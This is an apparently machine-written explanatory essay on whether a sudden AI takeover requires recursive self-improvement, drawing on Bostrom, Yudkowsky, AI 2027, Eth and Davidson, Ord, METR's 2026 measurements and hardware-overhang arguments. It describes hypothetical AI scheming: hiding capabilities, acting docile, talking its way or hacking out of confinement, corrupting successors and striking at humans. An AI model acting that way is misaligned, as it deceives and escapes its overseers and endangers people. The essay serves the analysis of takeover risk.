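# Does a fast AI takeover require recursive self-improvement?

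## The self-improvement stage in accounts of sudden AI takeover

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize control of the world from humans. Many accounts of a sudden takeover include a stage in which an AI becomes good at AI research and uses that skill to make an AI that is even better at it, and the cycle repeats until nothing can oppose the resulting AI. This loop is called *recursive self-improvement*. It may produce very fast, accelerating growth in ability, known as an *intelligence explosion*, an idea that goes back to a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good.

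The best-known account of a sudden AI takeover, and most of the vocabulary, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). People have disputed whether such a takeover requires recursive self-improvement almost since the book appeared (Victoria Krakovna and Alex Mennen were early doubters). The answer matters because if a sudden takeover does require recursive self-improvement, preventing one prevents the other. Otherwise, an AI could take over without it, even while people were watching carefully for it.

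*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. *Takeover* is the seizure of control, and either event could happen without the other. Katja Grace (2014) points out in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group note on Bostrom's book, that AI could come to far outdo the rest of humanity and still not be a single strategic unit, because different copies would work for different owners. In that case there would be a takeoff but no takeover. A takeover could also come before any takeoff, if AI of about human ability were enough to seize control.

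### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom sets aside why an AI would want control while he tells the story, and the discussion below also assumes a motive for takeover. The argument that AI systems would seek power is logically separate from the argument for an intelligence explosion, and either could fail even if the other succeeded. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini treat the two arguments separately in *Artificial Intelligence*.

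In the first phase, the *pre-criticality phase*, researchers build a "seed AI", a system that can help improve itself but cannot yet do so alone. Human programmers guide the work and do most of it, though the system's share grows.

The *recursive self-improvement phase* begins when the seed AI becomes better at designing AI than its programmers are. From then on, each improvement also improves the thing that does the improving. By the end of this phase the system is "strongly" superintelligent, which for Bostrom means vastly more capable than all of present-day humanity combined. (Plain *superintelligence* is a lower bar: AI far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work.)

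The next stage is *covert preparation*. The AI works out a plan and hides how capable it has become, perhaps by acting docile. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, it persuades them to connect it to the internet or hacks its way out. Then it gathers money, computing power and human helpers.

In the last phase, *overt implementation*, the AI no longer needs secrecy. It may start with a strike that eliminates humans and any machines that could resist, using weapons it has already developed and put in place. Bostrom says the AI might instead capture political processes or hijack existing weapons, or it might be so secure that it ignores people and builds over their habitat.

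By the time it strikes, the AI holds what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages great enough to achieve "complete world domination". How great they must be depends on the opposition. A technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, as the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes, and dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, adds a lower threshold, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI that reached only the lower threshold and struck too early might kill hundreds of millions of people without taking over.

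### How the loop is supposed to speed things up

Bostrom puts the speed of a takeoff into a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the AI. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the AI is to improve. Bostrom calls the formula qualitative, since none of its three quantities has an agreed unit, but invented numbers can illustrate how it behaves.

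| Case | Optimization power | Recalcitrance | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| More effort | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Easier improvements | 10 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Both at once | 20 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Harder improvements, but much more effort | 30 | 10 | 3 |

None of these rows requires a self-improvement loop. Effort can double because a promising system attracts money and staff. Recalcitrance can fall because an easy source of improvement becomes available. One such source is a *hardware overhang*, which exists when a new kind of AI arrives and there is already far more computing power than one copy needs. Bostrom's other example is ready-made knowledge. He imagines a system that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at enormous speed, and masters the Library of Congress within weeks. That source now looks largely used up, because language models learned from much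 of the internet as they became more capable.

The self-improvement loop makes optimization power depend on intelligence. Bostrom divides that power into contributions from the system itself, the project that runs it and the rest of the world. The *crossover* is the point at which the system's own contribution exceeds the other two combined.

In the simplest case after that point, all the effort comes from the AI and equals its intelligence *I*, while recalcitrance stays at a constant *k*. Then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*, so intelligence grows exponentially as *I* = *A*e^(*t*/*k*), where *A* is the starting level. If the AI starts at 100 and *k* is 10 months, it reaches about 739 after 20 months. If effort stayed fixed at its starting level, the AI would gain 10 a month and reach 300 in the same time.

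Bostrom's second example is more dramatic. Before the crossover, a constant outside effort *c* doubles the system's capacity every 18 months. For this to happen, recalcitrance must fall in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. At the crossover, the AI's own effort has grown to match the outside effort, and the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the one after that takes less. Capacity grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months after the crossover, which would have taken about 15 years at the old pace. Most of that growth comes at the end, since the system takes about 15.5 months to grow tenfold, a little over two more to reach a hundredfold, and about another week to reach a thousandfold.

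Bostrom offers both curves only as illustrations, and their shape depends on how recalcitrance changes. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) starts from the same formula and shows that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, effort and difficulty grow together, their ratio levels off, and ability ends up growing linearly. Benthall gives two reasons to expect something like this. The easy improvements are made first. Also, once a system's calculations are exact and run as fast as its hardware allows, it can improve its predictions only by getting new data or new machines from outside itself.

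Bostrom does mention rising recalcitrance, contrary to Benthall's claim, and argues that effort can grow faster, as in the last row of the table. The two disagree about which grows faster, and neither has a measurement. Benthall's model does show that a self-improvement loop can run without producing an explosion. Benthall then infers that without an explosion there is much less risk of catastrophe. This follows only if a takeover requires an explosion, which Benthall does not argue in the paper.

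### Three jobs in one stage

In Bostrom's sequence the self-improvement stage does three different jobs, and it is easy to run them together because one event does them all.

One function of the self-improvement stage is to make the AI able to win. The system enters the stage at roughly human level and leaves it with what Bostrom calls superpowers in six areas: improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic production. Grace explains in *Superintelligence 8* that a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. A decisive strategic advantage depends on having such skills, whether the AI got them through self-improvement or some other way.

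Not every step of a takeover plan requires superhuman abilities. Bostrom retells a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which an AI designs useful proteins, emails the matching DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory, tricks or pays someone to mix the vials that arrive, and builds up from there to advanced nanotechnology. Bostrom thinks the protein design and the nanotechnology require superhuman research ability, but finding a gullible person on the internet does not. AIs could also gain power without superior ability. Bales and colleagues mention that large numbers of copies could cooperate, or that humans could hand over power voluntarily.

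Even if the self-improvement stage happened, it might not make an AI powerful enough to take over. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review of the book is quoted by Grace, objects that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power. Bostrom argues that a modest increase in brain size and complexity gave humans dominance over other animals. Davis replies that the much larger increase before humans appeared brought no such dominance.

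The self-improvement stage also serves to make the takeover *too fast for a response*. In a fast takeoff, people can only carry out plans they have already made. In a moderate one, they can use existing institutions and defences but have no time to build new ones. In a slow one, they can try things, fail and try again. Secrecy can also prevent a response. Bostrom's AI conceals itself while it prepares, and people who don't know that something is wrong will not respond, however long they have.

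The remaining role of self-improvement in these accounts is to put the AI well ahead of its rivals. An AI that can overpower unaided humans may still face other AIs that are nearly as capable, so it matters how many months its project is ahead of the next one. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and human spaceflight, and found that the runner-up was between 1 and 60 months behind. A fast takeoff would take less time than even the shortest of those gaps.

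A slower takeoff may also leave the leader far ahead if it accelerates. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If the leader is six months ahead, its rival is still three months short of the crossover when the leader finishes.

If two projects follow the 18-month curve one month apart, the leader has about 4% more capacity at the old pace of doubling. By the time the leader has grown a thousandfold since its crossover, the follower has grown about 25-fold, and the same one-month lead gives the leader 40 times the follower's capacity.

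Whether a factor of 40 would be decisive is another matter. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's notes, estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. (One reader replied that an AI might only have to beat the world's armies, which are a small part of its economy.)

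The claim that a sudden takeover requires self-improvement can mean that, without it, an AI could not win at all, could not win quickly enough, or could not get far enough ahead of other AIs. These three claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false. For instance, ordinary training might produce an AI able to defeat an unprepared world while three competitors are a month from building an equally capable one.

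### What counts as self-improvement

"AI that improves itself" can mean two things. In the strict sense, *recursive self-improvement*, AI does the AI research, the resulting system is better at AI research, and the cycle repeats. The system can either rewrite itself or design a successor, and Bostrom treats the two as equivalent. In the weaker sense, *AI-accelerated research*, people still direct the work and AI speeds it up.

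The weaker case contains some feedback too, but it can be tiny. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace imagines that Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's own staff use it too, so they will make their next improvement faster. But if they spend 0.5% of their working time searching, they save only 0.05% of that time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast as the last. Google would have to supply nearly everything its employees use before a 10% improvement in its products made them nearly 10% more productive.

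The strength of the feedback loop depends on the share of the effort that comes from the AI. If the total effort is 100 and AI supplies 5, an AI twice as good raises the total to 105, which hardly anyone would notice. If AI supplies 40, the same doubling raises the total to 140. In the second case, the loop already adds substantially to progress, although the crossover has not arrived and people are nominally in charge. Grace doubts that a project would easily reach the crossover, because it would have to become a bigger source of its own progress than the whole outside world, and ordinary growth in funding and interest does not normally achieve that.

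The distinction matters more now than when the book came out. By 2026, AI has helped to build every frontier model, by writing code, generating training data or running experiments. If any such help counted as self-improvement, a takeover "without self-improvement" would be impossible by definition. The phrase therefore has to mean without a feedback loop that is essential to the takeover.

One way to apply this is to imagine freezing AI's contribution to AI research at some date, so that researchers keep the tools they have that day but get no further help from later, better models. If an AI would still become able to take over, about as suddenly and about as far ahead of its rivals, then the loop was not essential, however much code AI had written. If the takeover would no longer happen, or would stretch out over decades, then the loop was essential.

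## The view that takeover depends on self-improvement

The oldest argument for an intelligence explosion comes from Good's 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

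An intelligence explosion would follow only if the gains did not shrink too quickly. Suppose a machine designs a successor that is 10% better than itself, that successor designs one that is 5% better, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise, the "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats how quickly the gains shrink as the central open problem.

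Good's argument also gives no reason to think that an AI needs the explosion to be dangerous, since his machine beats every human at everything before the loop begins. Showing that the loop is necessary requires arguing that no AI could outgrow the rest of the world without it. Yudkowsky has done the most to make that case.

### Why ordinary progress might never produce a winner

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about self-improving AI. Robin Hanson, an economist, used the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In the 1960s Engelbart set out to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and so on. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Within a few years it had lost most of its funding and broken up. Hanson asked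 why self-improvement should run away in an AI when it had not done so for Engelbart's team.

Yudkowsky answered that it matters how quickly a project's output becomes its input. A computer mouse helps an engineer a little but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves its own thinking improves the thing that does the engineering. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), a post from the debate, he compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond, which gives the same exponential growth as Bostrom's simplest case.

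Human brains have stayed much the same while technology has improved roughly exponentially. Once the researchers themselves improve, Yudkowsky expected progress either to peter out or to "go FOOM", his phrase for an explosion. Only an unusually exact rate of diminishing returns, he thought, would hold it to a pace that people could follow. (One reader objected that the compound-interest equation allows any growth rate at all, with no line between slow and fast.)

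Others replied that chipmaking was already such a loop, because chip engineers use computers. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed testing this by asking how much more slowly Intel's engineers would develop the next generation of chips if they had to use computers from ten years earlier, or how much faster if they received sealed computers from ten years in the future. If the pace would change little, the loop is weak, however many computers the engineers use.

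A takeover also requires the leading AI to leave the others behind. The most advanced country doesn't pull further ahead every year, as we would expect if knowledge compounds. In 2013, Yudkowsky attributed this to knowledge crossing borders. China's economy was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. But our hominid ancestors kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees, because genes that improved hominid brains could not spread to chimpanzees.

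An AI that rewrites its own code might be in the hominids' position, because nobody else gets its improvements if they suit only its own design and its makers keep them secret. A late spurt in ability could then turn a seven-day lead into one large enough for the AI to shut down its competitors. Hanson, by contrast, expected AI projects to keep trading and copying innovations, as firms do. Yudkowsky suspected that without any way to reinvest intelligence, technology would change about as much from 2000 to 2100 as it had in the previous century.

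Grace, who doubted that takeoff would be fast, reached a related conclusion. She wrote in *Superintelligence 6* that overhangs of hardware or ready-made knowledge happen only once and that AI had probably used them up already, so an argument for fast growth has to rest on a huge increase in optimization power.

The strongest case that takeover requires self-improvement is therefore roughly as follows. To take over, an AI must be able to overcome everything the rest of the world can field against it, including other AIs. Ordinary human-led research can't give it that advantage, because other people can soon build the same things and the world has time to adapt. The advantage can come only from research that speeds up as the AI improves and whose results stay inside one project.

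The weakest step is the claim that the world can adapt to whatever ordinary research produces. Yudkowsky's evidence about shared progress comes from national economies, and it explains why one country does not get far ahead of the others. It does not show that the world can safely face every product of steady progress without preparation. An AI could be developed at an ordinary pace, with rivals close behind, and still be more than the world can handle when it arrives.

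### The engine of *AI 2027*

The best-known recent scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up the search for better algorithms. *AI 2027* measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as it would in three months without AI.

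The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in early 2027. It reaches 4 that spring, when the AI writes code better than any human, and about 50 by September 2027. At that rate, a week of research produces nearly a year of progress at the old pace, and a one-month lead over a rival is worth about four years. By then the AI doing the research is misaligned, and it designs its successor to serve its own goals instead of the company's.

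Automated research thus makes the AI capable, outpaces the people supervising it, and turns a small lead into a large one. But the takeover happens in only one of the scenario's two endings, and not until 2030. In the years before it, people hand the AI systems more and more of the economy and the armed forces. Even after an intelligence explosion that takes months, the AI needs a long period of quiet preparation before it strikes.

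### When a loop accelerates

In any such loop, better AI does more research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), worked out which of these two effects is stronger if AI does all AI research while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Any growth must then come from better software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data.

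They begin with a toy example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, so progress slows even though the workforce is growing.

Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes 4.5. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. If this continued forever, the whole series would take 8 months, at which point efficiency would be infinite. Improvements get harder in both versions, but because the workforce only doubles each time, the doublings get faster only if each is less than twice as hard as the last.

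The general version needs two quantities. Let *R* be all the research done so far and *S* the level of software, measured so that doubling *S* doubles the research AI can do each month. Eth and Davidson use *r* for the number of times software doubles whenever *R* doubles, which means that *S* = *R*^*r*. Since AI does all the research, *R* grows at a rate set by *S*. In suitable units:

d*R*/d*t* = *S* = *R*^*r*

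Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the last. The workforce doing that research is twice as large, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 times as long as the last. When *r* is above 1, this factor is less than 1, so each doubling takes less time and growth is faster than exponential. When *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes more time and growth is slower than exponential.

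For example, at *r* = 0.7 each doubling takes 2.7 times as much research and 1.35 times as long as the one before. At *r* = 3 it takes 1.26 times as much research and only 0.63 times as long. If the first doubling takes a month, the next few go like this:

| Doubling of software | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 19 days |
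| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Fourth | 74 days | 30 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 4.8 days |
| Total time to improve 32-fold | 300 days | 150 days | about 73 days |

At *r* = 3, the formula gives infinite ability after about 81 days. Nobody expects that, since *r* must fall as software approaches the best that a fixed set of chips can run. The *r* = 0.7 column may matter more for takeover. Eth and Davidson call that case a "fizzle", but it still brings a 32-fold improvement in ten months, perhaps similar to a year of frontier progress when they wrote, including gains from hardware growth. The system can already do all AI research before this improvement begins, so it might become able to take over during a fizzle.

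### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* before any loop exists by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the human effort behind it has grown. The research group Epoch did this for several fields, using the number of researchers as a proxy for effort. Eth and Davidson added a rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, since the typical algorithm improved by 28% a year while the number of programmers grew by about 7%.

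| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (90% range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give image recognition the most weight because it is the field closest to frontier AI. They then adjust upwards because these figures mostly measure efficiency. The figures leave out much of what developers gain by refining a model after its main training, and most of the gain from abilities that earlier systems lacked entirely. Accounting for either omission might double *r*. Their best guess for *r* at this point is between 1 and 4.

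The main objection is that all the data come from years when computing power was growing fast. AI researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require chips, so these estimates may attribute to extra researchers progress that came from extra chips. Each increase in computing power may also have made new algorithms easy to discover, because they work only at the new scale. If the supply of chips stopped growing, a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

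Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could plan experiments more carefully, stop them sooner, and focus on improvements that need little computing power. But Eth and Davidson accept part of the objection and lower their estimate to between 0.5 and 2.

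The threshold falls within that range. Researchers and chips increased together, so we can't tell from the historical record what either would have done alone. Eth and Davidson think an explosion is at least decently likely on fixed hardware but are not confident either way, which seems about right on this evidence. In reality, hardware would probably keep growing, which would make an explosion somewhat more likely.

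### How quickly each cycle can go

Even a high *r* may not be enough if each new model takes months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that developers could use part of every efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still train a model with ten times the effective computing power.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) examines how much depends on this shortening. He starts from the fact that equations like the one above treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain fed back into research at once. Real AI systems improve in steps, because people or AI systems have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*.

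He then asks what it would take for ability to approach infinity at a definite date, which he calls *singular growth*. The gains from successive cycles would have to add up without limit, and infinitely many cycles would have to fit into a finite time. For them to fit, their lengths would have to shrink towards zero fast enough. Cycles of two years, one year, six months and so on all fit into four years, but cycles of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on shrink too slowly, and their total length grows without limit.

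If improvement cycles don't get shorter, an AI can't reach infinite capability in a finite time, however much it improves in each cycle. Suppose every cycle takes six months, and an AI at level *A* adds *A*² to its level each time. Starting from 1, it reaches 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 within two years. This is faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite at every date. The continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity after one unit of time.

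Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor illustrates the same point. In the first reactor, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

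Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time between generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. A new way of making chips takes decades and a new training method takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but soon there is nothing left to improve that way. He therefore thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while generations were getting shorter, continue at a fast exponential rate once they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

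Ord's result counts against the most extreme curves, including Bostrom's 18-month example, which runs to infinity. It is much weaker evidence against takeover, because a takeover doesn't require infinite ability. As he says, an AI that only made research ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year. It would also widen the gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, and it could allow one misaligned system to corrupt all its successors.

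He cautions that most of these models measure how efficiently AI runs, because nobody agrees on how to quantify intelligence. Strictly speaking, they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour. They don't show whether a thousand times as much labour would amount to a superintelligence.

### The acceleration at Anthropic

By late 2026 there was direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research at one leading company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff working there from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team amounted to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed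 internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

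When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica also reports that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, but that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

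These figures allow a crude estimate of how strong the loop already is. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, or about 40% of the present pace. Bostrom's crossover requires more than half. The true share is probably higher than 40%, because AI was already helping somewhat during the baseline period.

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report. It redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other developers. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

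In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. The comparison with *AI 2027* is also loose, because *AI 2027* applies a multiplier to algorithmic progress, while METR measured scores on tasks with clear answers.

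A doubled pace shows that AI has accelerated research, but not that a runaway loop has begun. If Anthropic's researchers had to keep their October 2026 tools forever, they might continue to work at about double the old speed without accelerating further. If the pace kept rising because each new model was a better researcher than the last, that would be evidence of a strong loop. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the following year, but we cannot determine *r* from one measurement of speed.

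Faster research also does not by itself mean that existing models could take over. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July 2026 models were low, although METR thought those models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy.

### Sceptics who share the premise

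Some of the people least worried about takeover agree with Yudkowsky that it would require recursive self-improvement. They expect little danger because they expect self-improvement to be weak. Benthall, for example, argued that rising recalcitrance would limit it.

The philosopher David Thorstad gives the fullest version of this view in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues against the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He says this idea helped to shift charitable giving from global health to preventing a catastrophe from self-improving AI. If such rapid growth is implausible, it is no longer a reason to worry about that catastrophe.

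Thorstad argues that very fast growth rarely lasts. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated past population growth to an infinite human population in 2026. Ideas also become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept up the steady doubling known as Moore's law between 1971 and 2014, but their research productivity fell 18-fold, so they needed vastly more labour and capital.

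These examples show that improvements get harder, which Eth and Davidson's model already assumes. In the model, an explosion depends on whether they get harder faster than research effort can grow. Moore's law, one of Thorstad's main examples, is well above the threshold. Research effort grew 18-fold over 43 years, or a little over four doublings, while chip capacity doubled about 21 times, so *r* was roughly 5. Davidson's own estimates for computer hardware are between 5 and 7. If chips had been able to do the research that improved them, those returns would have been enough for an explosion.

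Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long growth would have to last. Defenders of the hypothesis have imagined machines a hundred or a thousand times as intelligent as people, or as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. A value of *r* measured over a few decades of human research is weak evidence about what happens after several further orders of magnitude. His objection is therefore strongest if a takeover needs an AI that far above us. If an AI could take over at a small multiple of human ability, the danger would remain even if growth levelled off early.

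The AI researcher Nathan Lambert takes a milder position in "Lossy self-improvement". He accepts that AI helps to build better AI but thinks friction removes much of the gain, so progress continues without a runaway acceleration. In a review of Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares, Clara Collier also treats a sudden leap in ability as necessary to the case for takeover.

### If the premise is false

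Sceptics argue that a sudden takeover is unlikely because it requires an intelligence explosion, which is itself unlikely. The dispute over *r*, chips and training times is almost entirely about how likely an explosion is. If a sudden takeover does not require one, the sceptics' conclusion does not follow, even if they are right that an explosion is unlikely.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 20% chance of an explosion and a 50% chance of takeover if one happens. If takeover is impossible without an explosion, the total risk of takeover is 10%. If they then see evidence of severe bottlenecks and halve their estimate of the chance of an explosion, the total risk also halves, to 5%.

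If there is also a 10% chance of takeover in a world with no explosion, the total risk starts at 18%, and the same evidence lowers it only to 14%. Of those 14 percentage points, 9 come from worlds where the sceptics are right and no explosion happens.

If takeover does not require recursive self-improvement, people who fear an intelligence explosion could not rule out takeover by stopping self-improvement, because any other routes would remain open. An explosion could still be dangerous, and the other routes could be unlikely, with recursive self-improvement the most probable way for an AI to take over.

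In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky calls recursive self-improvement the biggest and most interesting factor that could produce a sudden jump, but "nowhere near being the only such factor". He also lists a hardware overhang.

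## The view that spare computing power would be enough

An AI might also suddenly become more powerful without anyone improving it, by running on more chips. If there is a hardware overhang like the one Bostrom described when the AI first works, it can multiply as fast as somebody can install copies on other machines.

The chips don't have to be idle. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018), an entry by a forecasting research group, counts any hardware that people could divert to powerful AI once the software exists, so the chips may be busy recommending videos until then. The argument has four steps:

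1. Advanced AI lacks an algorithm, and computing power is already plentiful.
2. While researchers look for the algorithm, people keep buying more and better chips for other purposes.
3. When someone finds it, one copy of the resulting AI needs only a tiny share of those chips.
4. Its owner can therefore run it larger, faster or in greater numbers within days, and nobody has to do any further research.

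Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), imagine such an AI copying itself across the world's hardware until the copies outnumber people.

### Why a later arrival would be more sudden

Some early forecasters, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, expected human-level AI soon after chips as powerful as a human brain became cheap. Critics replied that having powerful enough hardware doesn't mean anyone knows how to write the software. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) worked out what each side should expect to happen next.

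If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about the largest machine its makers can afford, leaving little computing power for a second copy. But if the bottleneck is software, hardware will keep improving past the point where it could run one, and the surplus will grow every year until someone works out how to write the software.

Suppose one human-level AI takes one unit of computing power, the richest project can first afford a unit in 2030, and the amount it can afford doubles every two years.

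| Year the software arrives | Copies the project can run at once |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 |
| 2040 | 32 |
| 2050 | 1,024 |
| 2060 | 32,768 |

A project that succeeds in 2030 has to wait until 2032 to run a second copy, while one that succeeds in 2050 can run a thousand copies immediately. In his blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg concludes that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, and pessimists a late and very sharp one. He thinks it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and gradual.

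Sandberg suspected at the time that software was the real problem. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown 20-fold, without an equally large gain in machine intelligence.

A late but smooth takeoff is easier to defend than he suggests, because the software might arrive in pieces. Each partial advance would be useful, so companies would run it on as many chips as they could pay for. When the last piece arrived, the chips would already be running AI that was nearly as good, and the world would have had some time to get used to it. The overhang argument therefore works only if the last piece both comes late and makes a large difference.

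In Shulman and Sandberg's account, spare hardware also speeds up an intelligence explosion rather than replacing it, because the extra copies of the AI work on AI research. Spare hardware would be an alternative to recursive self-improvement only if the extra copies were enough for a takeover without any improvement to the AI itself.

### Which of these worlds 2026 resembles

Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in *H100-equivalents*, comparing how many basic operations a chip can perform per second with the number for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The comparison uses specifications on paper, and Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* warns that real performance can differ. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running.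 The stock had tripled in a year.

Few of those chips seem to be idle. The price of renting one for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, whereas a glut would have pushed it down. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models grows about 3.4-fold a year. Demand for tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, seems to grow about tenfold a year, though the evidence is rough.

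Chipmakers can't easily catch up with demand. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) identify the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, as the bottleneck in production. TSMC, which makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that its customers were still asking for more.

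Of the 20 million chips sold, 16 million are running, and the unused remainder is larger than the whole supply of any one AI developer. But most of these chips are waiting for buildings and power, so an AI could not use them within days either. In *What if we run out of capacity*, Tunguz quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, complaining in October 2025 of chips he could not plug in.

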